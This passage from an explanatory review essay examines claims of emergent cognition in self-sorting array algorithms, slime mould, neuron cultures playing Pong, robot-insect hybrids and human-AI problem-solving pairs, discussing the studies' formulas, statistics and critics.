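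In one example, the element 3 cannot swap into third place because a frozen element is there, so it goes to fourth place instead. This makes the array less orderly until 5 and 6 swap and the order improves again. The researchers call such a detour delayed gratification and score it as

D = (later gain in order − temporary loss) / temporary loss

If order falls by 2 points and then rises by 5, D is 1.5. With the bubble rule, average D rose from 0.24 with no frozen elements to 0.37 with three. Insertion showed a small rise, from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection had no clear trend. The researchers take the rises as evidence that the detours respond to obstacles and aren't random wandering. But no element checks whether a move has helped. In the example, an element following the selection rule tries the next position whenever a swap fails, and this happens to lead it around the obstacle.

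The researchers also suggest that the clustering may aim for a particular value, but it does not seem to be a goal by their own definition. The rules never swap two equal numbers, so if someone shuffled the ten 5s in a finished array, there would be no reason to expect the clusters to re-form. If someone put a 7 among the 5s, however, the bubble rule would move it back and restore the order.

In another test, one type of element sorted upwards and the other downwards. The arrays settled at between 38 and 74 per cent of full order, depending on the mixture, in what the researchers describe as an equilibrium after a battle. Anthropic's three agents with incompatible instructions also stopped fighting in many runs, and an observer who saw only the final state of their shared files might not be able to tell a truce from this kind of deadlock. Unlike the array elements, though, the agents left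 messages that help distinguish the two.

Zhang and colleagues accept that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. They argue that knowing the rules did not let anyone predict the clustering, so researchers should test even transparent systems for unexpected abilities. They reject Morgan's canon's recommendation to always choose the lowest estimate of a system's agency, because underestimating a system also has drawbacks. For example, engineers may miss something useful it can do.

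*Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* (2026), a short forum post by a critic using the name vladiim, objects that once each number moves independently, the system is no longer the textbook algorithm. Researchers have known for decades that simple local rules produce complex patterns, and the post argues that we should expect elements with different rules to separate. It offers no new analysis, but the researchers' own explanation supports its main point. The result is a warning for studies of mixed groups of AI agents, because agents that work at different speeds could form cliques without recognising or preferring their own kind.

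### Cognition as a matter of degree

The interpretation of the sorting results depends on a broader view, which Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, set out in detail. Michael Levin is an author of both papers. They treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, which cells, brains, AI agents and groups can all have to some extent. Instead of drawing a line between systems that have it and systems that don't, they place examples in three spaces:

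- The basal space contains systems such as bacteria, slime moulds and small robots made of living cells. Its dimensions are spatial, computational and developmental complexity.
- The neural space contains animals with nervous systems, along with robots and other artificial agents. Its dimensions are computational complexity, agency and the complexity of interactions between agents.
- The human–AI space contains pairs of people and machines. The text gives its dimensions as the AI's cognitive complexity, the person's control over the interaction, and the depth of exchange between them. The diagram has the person's cognitive complexity in place of control.

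All three spaces have large empty regions, which Solé and colleagues attribute to accidents of evolution, physical limits and the kinds of system people have tried to build. The positions are relative judgements, not measurements, so the size of a gap depends partly on who drew the diagram.

The paper does give a formula for agency, which is the dimension most relevant to AI agents:

𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|

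J is the distance from breakdown that a system can expect to maintain over some period, and π is its policy. Agency is therefore high if changing how the system acts would greatly affect its survival. Artificial systems mostly score low because people can copy, pause or restart them regardless of how they act. The agents in Emergence World would score higher inside their town, where running out of energy meant death, than outside it, where the company could restart the town. But a robot with one fixed rule for returning to its charger might also score high. The formula does not measure whether a system represents anyone else.

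Slime mould is a clearer case of the same difficulty. When researchers place it on a network of channels with food at certain points, it grows into a network that joins the food by short routes. Suppose two tubes of equal width join two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. If the total flow is 1 and the short tube carries q, the energy lost is proportional to

q² + 2(1 − q)²

This is smallest when q = 2/3, so the short tube carries twice as much as the long one. The mould reinforces the busier tube, which then carries an even larger share. Solé and colleagues call this hybrid cognition because the result depends on both the organism and the channels that people built. They write that the mould does not compute the solution internally "in any representational sense".

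Their opponents hold that cognition requires something more definite, such as the ability to represent things, and warn that a definition this broad could cover anything that responds to its surroundings. Levin told Thought Economics that the burden of proof lies with those opponents. Evolution and embryonic development are both gradual, so he thinks the default assumption should be a continuum unless someone makes the case for sharp categories.

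The categories are still useful when abilities develop gradually. Children learn to read gradually, but a child who can read a new page still differs from one who has memorised a familiar page. Similarly, two selling agents could both sense, process and act on prices while only one represented its rival. The graded view is useful for comparing very different systems, but it doesn't settle whether a seller represents its rival. Solé and colleagues would settle such cases by testing experimentally whether the methods of behavioural science help people predict and control the system. This is close to Dennett's test for the intentional stance, and it likewise allows different answers for different systems.

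José Halloy and his co-workers created a hybrid group by putting small robots among living insects and giving the robots the chemical signals and movements that the insects respond to. The insects accepted the robots, which could change the group's decisions even when outnumbered. The robots and insects had no shared history, but the designers had copied the insects' conventions into the robots. Because researchers can control the robots' behavior, this kind of hybrid is well suited to experiments in which they force a deviation and see how the animals respond.

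### Neurons that played Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan et al., 2022) describes the best-known experiment with living neurons, which connected human and mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons grew on an array of electrodes. Software stimulated them in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and moved the paddle according to the activity in two areas of the culture. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The researchers expected the neurons to reorganise in ways that made their input more predictable, which in this game meant missing less often.

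Rallies became longer within minutes but stayed short by human standards. Neural activity changes over time even without a game, so the experiment needed controls. Cultures that received information about the ball but no feedback on their actions did not show the same learning, which suggests that the improvement did not come from stimulation alone. The result doesn't show that the cultures represented a ball or a game. A further test would be to reverse the connections, so that activity that had moved the paddle up moved it down, and see whether the neurons adjusted.

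The word "sentience" in the title of Kagan and colleagues' paper caused more argument than the results did. They defined it narrowly, as responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, a definition that many simple learning programs would also meet. Most readers take the word to mean the capacity to feel, for which the experiment offers no evidence. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci et al., 2023) objected to the paper's language.

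Later research by some of the same team examined criticality, a state in which a network's neural activity is balanced between dying out and spreading without limit. Habibollahi and colleagues (2023) found that cultures came closer to this state when they received structured information about the game. Criticality was not enough for learning when the cultures received no feedback, and the researchers concluded that it can arise without higher cognition.

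Other groups have connected cultures of neurons to robots, so that the neurons' activity moves the robot and the robot's sensors stimulate the neurons. Solé and colleagues consider these systems a minimal form of embodied agency, but note that living neurons are fragile, hard to use in large numbers and capable of only a limited range of behaviour.

### People working with AI

Pairs of people and language models are far more capable, and researchers can test each partner alone on the same problem. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI model. GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B raised them by 23. People with lower ability gained the most, although those with higher ability still did best overall.

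To separate the person's contribution from the difficulty of the questions, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. On their scale, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. A model with two abilities predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one. Solving reasoning problems alone and solving them with AI are therefore different skills, though they may overlap.

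Riedl and Rosas, who reinterpret the study using information decomposition, report that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, by 0.80 on the model's scale (plausible range 0.59 to 1.01). People who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve (correlation 0.80). If people had only copied the AI's answers, the gains should have appeared mainly where the AI was right.

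This is good evidence against simple copying, but other explanations remain. A model that fails a question once may get it right when someone asks again in different words. People may also improve by looking at a problem a second time. Researchers could compare the pairs with an AI that received several automatic rewordings of each question, and with people who had a second attempt without help.

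A pair can succeed on such questions and still do worse than the AI overall. Suppose an AI alone answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. With a person, it gets 6 of the other 30 right, but the person talks it out of 10 correct answers, so the pair scores 66. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that pairs did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever partner was better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated review, found better results when the person and the AI divided the work.

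In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to guess a hidden word and could see the best guess so far. Mixed groups of people and AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI agents. This may be because people and models guess differently, so together they try a wider range of words. As with the mixed sorting rules, that would not require either side to understand the other.

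### Why only the person seems to adapt

Riedl and Weidmann also found that theory of mind predicted how well people worked with AI but not how well they worked alone. The quality of the AI's response also changed when a person considered its perspective more at a particular moment. This is a correlation, and people who are good at taking another's perspective may also write clearer questions.

Riedl and Rosas go further and report that AI access gave no benefit to people whose theory-of-mind score was zero. They estimate the effect at −0.07, but the plausible range, from −0.84 to 0.70, includes a benefit almost as large as the average gain on the questions the AI could not solve. The data therefore do not establish that such people gain nothing.

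Riedl and Rosas conclude that only the person adapts. Their argument starts from the variation in the results, which was only 0.658 of what the two-ability model predicted. If each partner had been adjusting to the other, the variation should have been greater than predicted, because some conversations would have gone unusually well and others unusually badly, depending on how the two adjustments fitted together. Allowing each person's benefit to change with the difficulty of the question did not improve the predictions. Each person seems to have brought a general skill, such as knowing when to delegate to, question or distrust the AI, and applied it in much the same way throughout.

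The AI did respond to what people wrote, since every message entered its context, but the claim is that it did not adjust its way of working to each person. The evidence for this is indirect, because an AI that adapted equally well to everyone would raise all the scores together, which would look like a steady benefit instead of extra variation. Riedl and Rosas also acknowledge that the data cannot isolate the effect of a particular pairing when there is only one AI partner. If Ann does well with one model, the reason could be her skill or something about how that model responds to her. Separating the two would require many people who each worked with several models. Researchers could also swap the person midway through a conversation without telling the AI, and see whether its help became less useful to the newcomer.

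*DPMT* (2025) describes an AI partner that builds an explicit model of the person it is playing with, and tests it in a cooperative game where the people had to follow fixed strategies, so only the AI could adapt. The AI scored higher than a rival system on all three maps. This shows that a designed model of a partner can be useful, at least when the partner is predictable, but not that such a model would arise without anyone designing it.

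Solé and colleagues describe people and language models as learning from each other. This is partly true over years, because people change how they work and developers train new models on what people write. But the evidence so far suggests that the person does most of the learning within a single conversation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) therefore argues for giving people practice and feedback, so they can learn when to take the AI's advice.
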